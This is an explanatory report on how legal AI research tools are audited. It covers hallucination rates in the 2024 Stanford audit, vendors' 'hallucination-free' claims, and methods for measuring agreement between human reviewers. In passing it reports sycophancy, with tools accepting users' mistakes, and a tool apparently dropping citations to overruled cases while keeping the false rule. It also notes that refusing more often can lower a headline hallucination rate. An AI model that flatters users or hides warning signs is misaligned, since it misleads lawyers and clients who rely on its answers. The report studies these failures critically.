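| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated at about the same rate across all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or left out citations for more than three-fifths of the questions. Among the remaining answers, its hallucination rate was more than twice that of Lexis+ AI. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often, so the rate needs to appear next to the share of incomplete answers.

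The rule that one false statement spoils an answer also counts against tools that write a lot. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of an error in each word, its hallucination rate would have been about

1 − 0.83^(350 ÷ 219) ≈ 26%

On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between 17% and 33%. A reader still has to find the extra errors, but labelling each claim would have shown a smaller difference between the two tools.

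Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of the hallucinations. One hallucination could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval: the tool missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: wrong place, statute or court, or overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
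| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the tool accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI made a naive retrieval error when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research made a reasoning error about *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online game *Second Life*. It reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property rights, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

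These causes are less certain than the labels because they had to be inferred. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received. If their inferences are right, a reviewer could often catch Westlaw's errors by reading the cited passage closely, but would more often have to look for a better source when checking Lexis+ AI.

### The dispute with the vendors

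Before the audit, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

Part of the dispute was about which product the researchers should have tested. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the audit covered only Ask Practical Law AI. This was a poor substitute because it searches articles by the company's own lawyers, not statutes and cases, which explains many of its incomplete answers. However, Thomson Reuters marketed the underlying collection as help with legal questions in all major practice areas, so testing Ask Practical Law AI was not unreasonable.

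After the first results came out, the company provided access to AI-Assisted Research, and the team ran the same questions on it in late May 2024. It answered 42% of them accurately, compared with about 20% for the product tested first, but its hallucination rate was nearly twice as high.

The other disagreement was about the word "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use it only for cases, statutes or regulations that don't exist. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which is broader but would still exclude an answer that is mostly right. When LexisNexis released a second-generation tool after the audit, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

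Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be free of hallucinations. Their objection to the advertising is fair, because a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably assume that the cited cases support the answer. LexisNexis's narrower promise still has some value, since courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that don't exist.

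The labelling instructions include a "fabricated" label for invented sources, but the headline rates don't separate these from other hallucinations, so they don't show how much lower the rates would be if only invented sources counted. The examples in the paper give a rough idea. Of the twenty hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, nineteen involve only real sources. The other is a nonexistent paragraph that Westlaw cited in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, although the rule it named, Rule 4007, exists.

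One of the ten Westlaw examples involved an invented source. If the ten were typical, counting only invented sources would lower Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to about 3%. None of the six Lexis+ AI examples involved an invented source, so its rate would fall from 17% to nearly zero. Magesh and colleagues chose the examples to show different kinds of mistake, so these figures are only illustrative. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, so it probably did invent some sources.

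The same Westlaw answers therefore have an error rate of roughly 3% if only invented sources count as errors, and 33% under the audit's definition of hallucination. That second rate rises to 44% if the auditor excludes incomplete answers from the total. The error rate is 58% if every answer not labeled "accurate" counts as an error.

The narrowest definition also misses errors that come with no citation. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was hiding citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the software removed the citation that would have warned the reader but left the false statement in place.

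### Newer tests

Afane and colleagues tested the newer fifty-state survey tools on the same two platforms. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key but gave 596 false positives, while Lexis+ AI found 29% and gave 97 false positives.

These figures may be somewhat unfair to the vendors. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools. They also rechecked the apparent errors of STARA, which their own research group had helped to build, but didn't do the same systematically for the commercial tools. For example, when asked which states help unemployed people start businesses, Lexis+ AI found two states that the answer key had wrongly left out, and both count as errors in its 64% figure.

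Many errors probably remain, especially for Westlaw AI. Its 42% error rate here isn't comparable with the 33% hallucination rate from 2024, because the product and the questions are different, and yes-or-no scoring counts a correct answer with bad citations as correct.

The Vals AI report doesn't fill this gap, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI invited the most widely used legal research vendors, but those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier study opted out of this one. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

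The successors to the 2024 chat tools probably hallucinate less, since the models behind such tools are now much better. To measure the improvement, reviewers would need to run the newer tools on comparable questions and apply the 2024 labels again.

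## How do two-reviewer checks work, and how often do the reviewers agree?

An error rate is unreliable if it depends heavily on who did the review, so researchers have two people label the same items separately and then compare the labels. In recent studies of legal material, the two reviewers chose the same label for between 15% and 88% of the items, depending on the study. Reviewers usually agree when they only have to compare a claim with the passage it cites, but they often choose different labels when they must first find the governing provisions, even if they reach the same conclusion.

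### A blind second reading of a sample

In the 2024 Stanford audit, one of three labellers graded each answer, and a fourth person then regraded a random sample of 48 answers. Magesh and colleagues stratified the sample, drawing answers from every tool and every type of question. They took slightly more answers to questions that ask for a formal case citation, because those questions are especially technical.

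The fourth labeller couldn't see the first labels, didn't discuss the work with the other three, and knew the labelling rules only from the written instructions. A reviewer who sees an earlier label may look for reasons to accept it. Reviewers who talk to each other may develop unwritten habits, such as forgiving a small mistake in a date, and then agree without following the published rules. Keeping the fourth labeller apart tested whether a newcomer could reproduce the results from the instructions alone.

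Qian and colleagues asked two people with legal training to label 148 claims with the same four labels as their software, without seeing its verdicts. The sample held 37 claims from each of the software's labels. The researchers didn't tell the reviewers this, since they might otherwise have adjusted doubtful labels to even out the totals. Hiding which product produced an answer would also help, because a reviewer may judge a tool with a bad reputation more harshly. This is difficult with commercial tools because their answers differ in length and layout.

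In the Stanford sample, the fourth labeller chose the same final label for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%). The check measures how consistent the labels are, but it can correct only a few of them. The full audit put 202 questions to each of four systems, including GPT-4, for a total of 808 answers. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reader would have labelled about 118 of these differently, but the check found only seven of them. The sample is also too small to show whether one of the original labellers was stricter than the others, because each contributed only about 16 answers to it if they shared the work equally.

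How much the disagreements affect the published error rates depends on their direction. If the fourth labeller added as many hallucination labels as they removed, the rate would stay the same. If all seven disagreements went one way, the rate in the sample would move by 15 percentage points. The agreement figure alone doesn't show the direction of the disagreements.

When the team added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to the study, it rechecked every hallucination label, and the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI rose only from 19% to 20%. This is some further reassurance that the labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence than a blind reading because a team that rechecks its own labels is likely to repeat its habits.

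### Reading everything twice

Two people can check every item if they have enough time. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LabourCrew* for 500 questions and answers about the Bangladesh Labour Act, 2006, which they wrote to test an AI system. Two researchers drafted each item together. An expert in labour law and a graduate student, neither of whom had drafted the items, then checked each one using only the statute and recorded their judgements before seeing each other's.

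The reviewers then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on an answer, without voting or bringing in a third person. They changed a label only if the discussion showed that it was wrong. Where the statute was ambiguous, they added a note to the item instead of forcing a decision.

Reviewers need to record their judgements separately before discussing them, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how often they agreed independently. The two reviewers scored 0.86 before their discussion on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement. Recording judgements separately also stops the more confident reviewer from influencing the other before the discussion, though a student may still defer to an expert during it.

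The two readings weren't entirely independent, since both reviewers started from the same draft answer. They might have differed more if each had written their own. Faria and colleagues also set the difficulty of each question by its category, so all questions that combine several provisions count as hard. Reviewers who agree on the category will therefore agree on the difficulty. If the 0.86 covers both labels, it partly counts the same judgement twice.

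This figure also describes the answer key, not the AI system's answers. To assess the answers, two evaluators rated a sample of the system's legal opinions from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Faria and colleagues report average ratings between 4.52 and 4.79 but no measure of agreement, and averages can't show whether the evaluators agreed. If one evaluator gave a 5 to the first half of the opinions and a 4 to the rest, and the other did the reverse, the average would be 4.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, similar to the published figures, even though the two never gave the same opinion the same rating.

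Researchers who compile laws by hand used two-reviewer checks long before AI surveys existed. In policy surveillance, a team turns the laws of many states into a table of coded answers, which other researchers can use to study the laws' effects. The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University publishes such tables on its LawAtlas website. The method includes redundant coding, in which two researchers separately answer the same questions about the same state's law and a supervisor compares the results. The share of answers that differ is called the divergence rate. The team may need to rewrite an ambiguous question if the rate is high, and can reasonably double-code only a sample of the remaining states if it is low.

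Redundant coding suits AI surveys well because both people start from the statutes, so one can find a provision that the other missed. This is unlikely if both only check the citations in an AI answer.

The divergence rate can still be misleading when a provision is rare. Suppose three of the fifty states have it, and one coder finds all three while the other finds none. They disagree on only three states, so the divergence rate is 6%, even though the second coder missed every state that has the provision.

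### Settling or removing disagreements

Some teams have a third person settle disagreements between the two reviewers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) includes a case study on India's rules for rooftop solar panels. Each case is an invented application with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a record from the utility. The reviewers decided whether to approve the application, at which stage a rejected one failed, and which clauses determined the result. Two authors divided the cases between them, but both labelled a shared set of 20. The third author resolved their disagreements using their notes and the source documents.

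The two reviewers were supposed to meet before adjudication, which might have cleared up simple slips, but the team dropped the meeting to save time. The adjudicator had led the work on the AI-assisted answer key and so wasn't neutral. The key was hidden during adjudication, which prevented copying, but the adjudicator may still have read the clauses the same way as before. Even so, the adjudicated labels contradicted the key's outcome in 18 of 60 cases, so the adjudicator was evidently willing to depart from it.

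To estimate how much adjudication can help, suppose the questions are yes-or-no, each reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Result of the two readings | Share of questions | Wrong after adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 0% |
| They disagree | 18% | 1.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 1% |

If the adjudicator is also right 90% of the time, the final error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one reviewer. More than a third of the remaining errors are in answers the first two reviewers agreed on, which the adjudicator never reads. A team could catch some of these errors by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed answers.

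Another option is to remove disputed items. In *STARD*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a test from 1,543 questions that members of the public had put to a Chinese government legal advice website. Two annotators from law schools chose the relevant articles for each question from a collection of 55,348. The team kept a question only if both chose the same articles. This produces an undisputed answer key but probably removes many of the hardest questions, so a tool will score better on the test than on the questions people really ask. Qian and colleagues similarly set aside the 17 claims on which their annotators disagreed and scored their software on the other 131.

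If the labels are very detailed, removing disputed cases can leave very few. Shah and colleagues dropped the 18 cases in which the adjudicated outcome differed from the key's. They had originally planned to also drop cases in which the deciding clauses differed, which would have left six of the 60.

Afane and colleagues describe how they rechecked STARA's apparent errors but don't give the number of reviewers or an agreement rate, so readers can't tell whether a second person confirmed each correction.

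Still, ordinary disagreement between reviewers would hardly change STARA's corrected accuracy of 92%. The corrections added about 148 right answers out of 1,647. If a second reader rejected 15% of them, roughly the rate of disagreement in the 2024 audit, accuracy would fall by only 1.3 percentage points. A bias towards STARA would matter more, and a second reader from the same research group might share it.

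### How Cohen's kappa works

Two reviewers can agree often just because they both use one label most of the time. If each labelled 95% of answers "correct" at random, without reading any of them, they would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. For each label, the chance agreement is the share of items the first reviewer gave that label multiplied by the second reviewer's share for it. The overall chance agreement is the sum of these products across all labels.

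In the 2024 audit, the three commercial tools averaged about 42% accurate answers, 35% incomplete and 22% hallucinated. Two reviewers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about

0.42² + 0.35² + 0.22² ≈ 0.35

of the answers. The published results imply nearly the same figure. Magesh and colleagues report an agreement of 0.854 and a kappa of 0.77, and these fit together only if chance agreement was about 0.37:

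(0.854 − 0.366) ÷ (1 − 0.366) ≈ 0.77

By chance, the labels would have differed on about 63% of the answers. They actually differed on 15%, which is 77% less.

These figures are imprecise because the sample was small. For 41 agreements out of 48, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 93%, which corresponds to a kappa between about 0.57 and 0.89 if chance agreement stays the same. Magesh and colleagues call their agreement "substantial", the conventional term for a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80, but the lower end of the range would be only "moderate". Whether the labels are reliable enough depends on what they are used for.

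Kappa does show the problem with the rare provision. The coder who found nothing answered "no" for all fifty states, so the two coders would be expected to agree on 94% of states by chance, the same as the observed agreement. Kappa is therefore 0, even though the low divergence rate looked good.

Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two reviewers and missing labels. With two reviewers and simple labels, it is usually close to kappa.

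### Agreement in recent studies

In *IndicIPR-QA*, Islam and Abulaish (2026) used GPT-4o to write questions about India's intellectual property statutes, each with an answer copied word for word from the law. Two law graduates then rated 200 of these question-answer pairs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on the clarity of the question, the correctness of the answer, and whether the answer was no longer than necessary.

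| Study | Task | Sample | Reviewers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Compare a claim with its cited passage | 148 claims | Two law-trained collaborators | 88.5% | 0.85 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Label a whole AI answer | 48 answers | Three labellers, then a fourth | 85.4% | 0.77 |
| Faria and colleagues | Check drafted questions and answers | 500 items | Labour-law expert and graduate student | Not given | 0.86 (alpha) |
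| Shah and colleagues | Decide an application | 20 cases | Two authors, not lawyers | 80% | 0.60 |
| Shah and colleagues | Name the stage at which it failed | 20 cases | Same | 85% | 0.79 |
| Shah and colleagues | Name the exact deciding clauses | 20 cases | Same | 15% | 0.14 |
| Su and colleagues | Find the relevant articles | 1,543 questions | Pairs from law schools | Not given | 0.53 |
| Islam and Abulaish | Rate the clarity of a question | 200 pairs | Two law graduates | Not given | −0.01 |
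| Islam and Abulaish | Rate whether an answer is minimal | 200 pairs | Same | Not given | 0.31 |

Only the studies in the top two rows measure agreement on AI-written legal answers, and together they cover fewer than 200 items. The other studies are about answer keys or test questions, but their reviewers faced many of the same difficulties.

### Finding the law and judging a passage

The annotators who worked with Qian and colleagues had the easiest task, because software had already split each answer into claims and every claim came with the passage it cited. The labellers in the 2024 audit had to assess whole answers and decide whether the cited law was relevant and still valid. In the solar study, the reviewers had to find the relevant clauses themselves, and they named the same set in only three of 20 cases.

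They reached the same decision in 16 of those cases, so in at least 13 they agreed on the decision but recorded different clauses. A few of these differences were only in notation, such as "4.2" for "4(2)". The comparison also counted reviewers as disagreeing if one named two clauses and the other named only the first. The gap between agreement on decisions and agreement on clauses is too large to be due to chance, even in this small sample. The 95% interval is about 58% to 92% for agreement on the decision and 5% to 36% for agreement on the clauses.

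Su and colleagues' kappa of 0.53 also comes from a search. With 55,348 articles and fewer than two relevant ones per question, two annotators would agree on more than 99.99% of articles by chance, because both would leave almost all of them out. Kappa is then roughly the share of one annotator's chosen articles that the other also chose, so each annotator found about half of what the other found.

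The 0.53 figure is only a rough guide. The researchers calculated it for 1,543 questions, which is also the number left after they removed the disputed ones. The annotators should have agreed perfectly on those, so the researchers probably used an earlier set of labels, but they don't explain this.

When reviewers check answers from legal research tools, a high kappa for checking citations is weak evidence that they would also agree on what an answer has left out. Measuring that agreement would require a test in which both reviewers search the law themselves.

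### How the labels affect the figure

The number of labels also affects how often reviewers agree. When the two graduates in Islam and Abulaish's study rated whether answers were minimal, their kappa was only 0.31, but most of their disagreements were about whether an acceptable answer deserved a 2 or a 3. Both gave 151 of the 200 answers an acceptable grade of at least 2, and both gave 36 a grade of 1. They disagreed about whether the other 13 were acceptable. If they had only accepted or rejected each answer, they would have agreed on 93.5% of them, with a kappa of about 0.81.

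A weighted kappa that treats a one-grade difference as a quarter as serious as a two-grade difference gives 0.61. The same ratings can therefore produce a kappa of 0.31, 0.61 or 0.81, depending on how much a one-grade difference counts.

Magesh and colleagues measured agreement after merging more detailed labels into three. If one reviewer thinks an answer states the law wrongly and another thinks it is right but cites the wrong case, both labels become "hallucinated" and the reviewers count as agreeing. This is reasonable if only the hallucination rate matters, but less so if the auditor also wants to report why tools fail.

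Kappa can also be higher when there are more labels. In the solar study, agreement was 80% on the decision and 85% on the stage of failure, a difference of one case in 20, but kappa was 0.60 for the decision and 0.79 for the stage. Reviewers had more stages than decisions to choose from, so chance agreement was only about 29% for the stage, compared with 50% for the decision.

Kappa also depends on how evenly the labels occur. Qian and colleagues took equal numbers of claims from each of the software's four labels, since a random sample might have contained too few miscited claims to test. As a result, chance agreement between their annotators was only about 25%. In ordinary answers, most claims may well be supported. If 85% were supported and the other three labels had 5% each, chance agreement would be 73%, and the same raw agreement of 88.5% would give a kappa of 0.57. Two people checking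 everyday output are therefore unlikely to reach the study's kappa of 0.85.

### High ratings with a kappa near zero

Islam and Abulaish's two graduates both found 198 of the 200 questions (99%) acceptably clear, yet their kappa for clarity was −0.008. Islam and Abulaish attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale and there was almost no variation for the graduates to agree on.

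When reviewers reject very few questions, a small change in their decisions can change kappa greatly. Suppose each graduate had accepted 199 questions and rejected one, but not the same one. They would have agreed on 99% of the questions. Chance agreement would have been 0.995² + 0.005², or 99.005%, so kappa would have been about −0.005. If they had both rejected the same question, kappa would have been 1.

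The sample had too few unclear questions to test whether the two graduates would recognise one, so this result doesn't show that they were careless or that the questions were unclear. The 99% is the share of questions that both rated acceptable, not the share they gave the same score, so it includes questions that one scored 2 and the other scored 3.

The same problem will become more common in audits of AI tools as the tools improve. If a tool is right 98% of the time, two competent reviewers may have a low kappa because they disagree on a handful of answers. Auditors should therefore publish the full table of how often each pair of labels occurred, so that readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and the direction of the disagreements.

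### Training and shared authorship

These studies don't show whether lawyers agree more often than people without legal training, though one would expect them to. The reviewers in the solar study weren't lawyers, and they had the lowest agreement when naming clauses, but they also had one of the hardest tasks. Either could explain the low agreement. To separate the effect of legal training from that of task difficulty, a study would have to give the same cases to lawyers and non-lawyers.

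Reviewers who work together probably agree more than strangers would. Qian and colleagues' two annotators were collaborators on the project, and they also provided the ratings used to test the model that graded the system's answers. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators' labels may share a bias towards what the team expected. In the solar study, the reviewers and the adjudicator were all co-authors. Hiding reviewers' labels from each other can't remove assumptions they already share. The fourth labeller in the 2024 audit was a better safeguard because they knew the labelling process only from the written instructions.

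### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between two reviewers is good evidence that an answer is right if their mistakes are unrelated, but in legal research mistakes are often related. If two people each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the questions, and about 99% of the answers they agree on are right.

Two reviewers who both relied on FindLaw's old copy of the Vermont statute would have agreed on an outdated answer. Islam and Abulaish's check had a similar weakness because the screen the graduates used cut off long passages, so both could have approved an answer without seeing an exception further down.

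Detailed instructions can also lead reviewers to agree on a debatable result. In the 2024 audit, some questions asked for a case that doesn't exist. Under the written rules, the reply "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal to answer. Two reviewers who follow this rule will agree every time, but their agreement isn't evidence that the difference in wording matters to a lawyer. Auditors who used the opposite rule could have an equally high kappa and report different accuracy rates.

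Two reviewers can also overlook the same omission. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the annotators saw only the claims the software had extracted, so neither could flag a claim the software had left out.

Agreement can be low even when neither reviewer is wrong. In the solar study, several sets of clauses could support the same decision, so two reviewers who named different clauses may both have been right.

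Reviewer error also makes small differences in scores less reliable. Faria and colleagues' system releases a claim only if its trust score is above a threshold, which they set to keep the rate of wrongly accepted claims below 10%. They measured a rate of 8.1%. But the threshold depends on a legal reviewer's labelling of claims as faithful or unfaithful to the statute. If a second reviewer labelled even a few in a hundred differently, the margin of 1.9 percentage points could disappear.

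Planting known errors is a more direct way to measure reviewers' accuracy. An auditor could alter some correct answers, by replacing a current statute with a repealed one or swapping two citations, and mix them in with the rest. Shah and colleagues tested AI judges with errors of this kind, and the method would work equally well for people. Unlike agreement between reviewers, the share of planted errors that each reviewer catches shows how reliable that reviewer is.

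## Why do reviewers disagree about what counts as an error?

Two careful reviewers may label the same answer differently because one of them made a mistake. In one large study of lawyers' document review, mistakes explained more than nine in ten disagreements. Disagreements about statutory surveys are harder to explain, because a survey question can leave something open, a legal concept can have unclear limits, and two reviewers can have different uses for the answer in mind. Rereading the statute corrects a mistake, but it usually doesn't resolve disagreements that arise for these other reasons.

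### Questions that leave something open

One LaborBench question concerns how states calculate a claimant's weekly benefit. Some states base it on wages in the claimant's best quarter, others on wages over several quarters, a whole year or the average week. STARA's answer for Michigan was a weekly-wage method, which sets the benefit at 67% of a worker's average after-tax weekly wage. Its answer for Indiana was a best-quarter method. Both formulas are in the state codes, but Michigan's applies only to benefit years that began before October 1, 2000, and Indiana's only to claims filed before July 2012.

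Afane and colleagues labelled both answers reasoning errors, though they acknowledge that the question didn't specify whether an expired provision counts. One argument for their label is that a person who asks how a state calculates benefits normally wants to know the current method. The best argument against it is that the legislature left these formulas in the code, where they would still govern a dispute over a claim from the years when they applied.

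STARA's answer for Indiana can also be defended because its explanation, that the state "historically used" the method for claims filed before July 2012, is true. The Michigan answer also gives the date, but it begins "Michigan uses". A reviewer who reads the explanations could reasonably pass Indiana and fail Michigan, while one who looks only at the "yes" would fail both.

Many of the 44 STARA answers labeled "reasoning error" involve expired provisions. Even if all 44 did, counting them as correct would raise the tool's corrected accuracy only from 92% to about 95%.

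Another test question is whether a state's definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. Westlaw AI answered yes for 41 states, and Afane and colleagues count this as a failure because those states copy the federal thresholds for wages and weeks of work. But they note that states with identical thresholds may have different exemptions for farm workers, domestic employees or nonprofit organisations. If a different exemption counts as a different definition, some of the 41 answers may be right.

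A reviewer may sometimes grade an answer against a different question from the one the tool was asked. The researchers' printed example shows different questions for Westlaw AI and the other tools, although they write that they kept the questions identical when they shortened the background for Westlaw AI. The other tools' prompt asks whether the state has specific provisions on alcohol and illegal drugs, while the Westlaw prompt asks whether the state looks beyond the last employer when it disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, Westlaw AI could have answered correctly and still been marked wrong, though the mistake may be only in the printed table.

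### Concepts with unclear limits

A self-employment assistance programme lets unemployed people start a business while they continue to draw benefits. Minnesota's CLIMB programme allows benefits during entrepreneurial training. Afane and colleagues counted it as "functionally equivalent" and added Minnesota to the list. That makes sense for a policymaker, who cares more about what claimants can do than about a programme's name. But training to run a business differs from running one, and a claimant who finishes the course and opens a shop may need a different rule. Reviewers who count equivalents must also each decide how similar a programme has to be.

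Wyoming is difficult to classify because its state commission can define a different base period by regulation. The researchers didn't count this power as an alternative base period. The commission might, for example, use it to set a single new period for everybody, which would give no fallback to people who lack enough wages in that period.

The best argument for STARA's answer is that the commission may have used its power to create such a fallback for claimants in Wyoming. The researchers found no evidence of a regulation like that, but they don't report searching for one. They were more generous on self-employment assistance, where they counted California and Washington because those states had authorising statutes, even though neither had an active programme. The Department of Labor's method for that question includes authorising legislation. But a reviewer who concluded from California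 that unused authority always counts would get Wyoming wrong.

Missouri's statute explicitly provides an "alternate base period", the four most recently completed quarters, for claimants who lack sufficient wages. The Department's compilation leaves Missouri out, and Afane and colleagues labelled this an omission. But the section also contains conditions tied to the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a federal stimulus law. If those conditions failed or have lapsed, the provision gives a claimant no more than Michigan's old formula does, and the Department's lawyers may have left it out on purpose. The researchers counted the provision because the core authorisation is there, but they did not report whether anyone had met the conditions. This is the least secure of the borderline labels and the easiest to fix, because a reviewer could look up whether the conditions were met.

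The last example is a medical exception. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado lets people look only for part-time work if they document a physical or mental impairment. The researchers counted this as a "yes" to whether searching for part-time work is acceptable. Most claimants would find that answer misleading. A healthy parent who wants part-time work could act on it and lose benefits. In defence of the "yes", the survey recognises medical exceptions as one category of part-time rule, alongside unrestricted rules and rules for people with a history of part-time work.

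The researchers reached the opposite conclusion on the base period question. Texas lets people who couldn't work because of illness or injury use an earlier set of quarters, but the researchers labelled a "yes" for Texas an error because the rule isn't open to every claimant. The survey has a separate category for these "extended" base periods, so both labels follow its conventions. Someone who had only the questions could easily label both states the same way.

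The statute printed under Colorado's name is probably Connecticut's. It doesn't contain the subsection that the researchers describe, and its history note begins "1949 Rev., S. 7507", a form that Connecticut's code uses. Colorado may well have the exception, but a reader can't confirm it from the printed text.

### Different uses for the same answer

Reviewers who imagine different readers will disagree about how serious an error is, even if they agree on every fact. In the 2024 Stanford audit, Lexis+ AI described the California decision *People v. Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overruled it. A lawyer who copied this false answer into a court filing would have been in trouble, but one who used the tool only to find cases would have opened *Lopez* and learned the current rule. An overruled decision can also be useful to someone writing the history of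 a doctrine or looking for arguments that a later court rejected.

The same citation can count in a tool's favour in one audit and against it in another. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots do work that American states reserve for licensed lawyers. Anyone may give general legal information, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a person's own situation. The researchers turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed advisers into test conversations and wrote a rubric for each question. In a foreclosure case, a reply that lists the usual options is information, but one that tells the user which document to file is legal advice. If the user then asks for authorities to cite, naming a specific one also counts as unauthorised practice. In the 2024 Stanford audit, by contrast, an answer without authorities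 counted as incomplete.

Escher and colleagues also recruited four practising attorneys, one for immigration, one for foreclosure and two for personal injury. Each read ten conversations alongside the rubrics and the researchers' labels. The researchers asked them whether the labels applied the rubric correctly, whether the chatbot got the law right, and whether the service met professional standards.

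The paper reports what the attorneys thought of the advice and the service but not of the labels, so it gives no independent measure of how accurate the labels were. Even if the attorneys had agreed with the labels, that would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because they could see the labels as they read. The paper also doesn't report how often the two personal injury attorneys agreed with each other.

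The attorneys' criticisms show what a practitioner counts as an error. Several chatbots, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested ways to stop a foreclosure sale, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney objected that the most important step was to understand the owners' finances and find out whether a delay would help them. A personal injury attorney noticed that chatbots didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. Even when a chatbot described the law accurately, attorneys sometimes judged the advice poor because it ignored the current risks of dealing with the authorities. A reviewer who compares claims with statutes would pass such an answer.

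### How much disagreement is simply mistake?

Reviewers also misread things, and the paper by Afane and colleagues contains a small example. The answer key's list for the alternative base period omits twelve states. Westlaw AI answered yes for all twelve, and a summary table lists one of these answers, Missouri, as correct. An appendix lists all twelve as errors, but Missouri isn't among them. Adding Missouri would make thirteen states outside the key, so at least one label or count must be wrong.

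Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, studied how common plain mistakes are when lawyers review documents in bulk. In American civil lawsuits, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that match the other side's request. In a 2009 exercise at the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference, law students and contract attorneys labelled 49,285 documents against seven mock requests. Participating teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals using written guidelines. The teams appealed against 2,976 labels, about 6%, and won 89% of the appeals.

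Some of the overturned labels are hard to defend. One request was for anything about the destruction of documents, and a contract attorney rejected an e-mail whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Another was for documents about fantasy football, and a contract attorney rejected a message that read "You owe $80 for fantasy football."

Grossman and Cormack expected most of the disagreements to be closer calls than this. They took up to fifty overturned labels of each kind for each request, about 620 in all, and relabelled the document behind each one as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. "Arguable" meant that informed, reasonable people might disagree.

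| Senior lawyer's decision | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Only about 5% were arguable overall, but the share varied by request and reached 20% for documents that the senior lawyer had ruled responsive to a request about a type of commodity deal.

The sample probably makes disagreement look more clear-cut than it was, because it includes only successful appeals and the teams had reason to pursue those they thought they could win. The 324 failed appeals may have been closer calls, but even if all were arguable, the arguable share would rise only to about 15% of all appeals. On this evidence, most disagreements about responsiveness are mistakes.

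A smaller test suggests that one person's sense that a document is clear is weak evidence that it is. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about document destruction. When Cormack relabelled the sample for that request, he called nine of her decisions arguable and one wrong. She then reread those ten documents in random order, without seeing the earlier labels. Of the nine he had called arguable, she found only one arguable. The other eight seemed clear to her, but her answer on three of them was the opposite of her original decision. This doesn't mean that senior lawyers usually contradict themselves, because these were the most doubtful documents in the sample and "arguable" hadn't been an option in her original review.

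Reviewers may disagree because some are mistaken or because the question is ambiguous, and low agreement alone doesn't show which. Grossman and Cormack (2012) demonstrated this with a game in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, a longer version of the study. They showed eleven specialists in document disclosure, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to pick, without using a ruler, those that were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so each had a definite right answer. The players still agreed with each other on anywhere from 12% to 100% of the letters, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Two players agreed perfectly because neither picked any letters, and both were wrong about nine of the 25.

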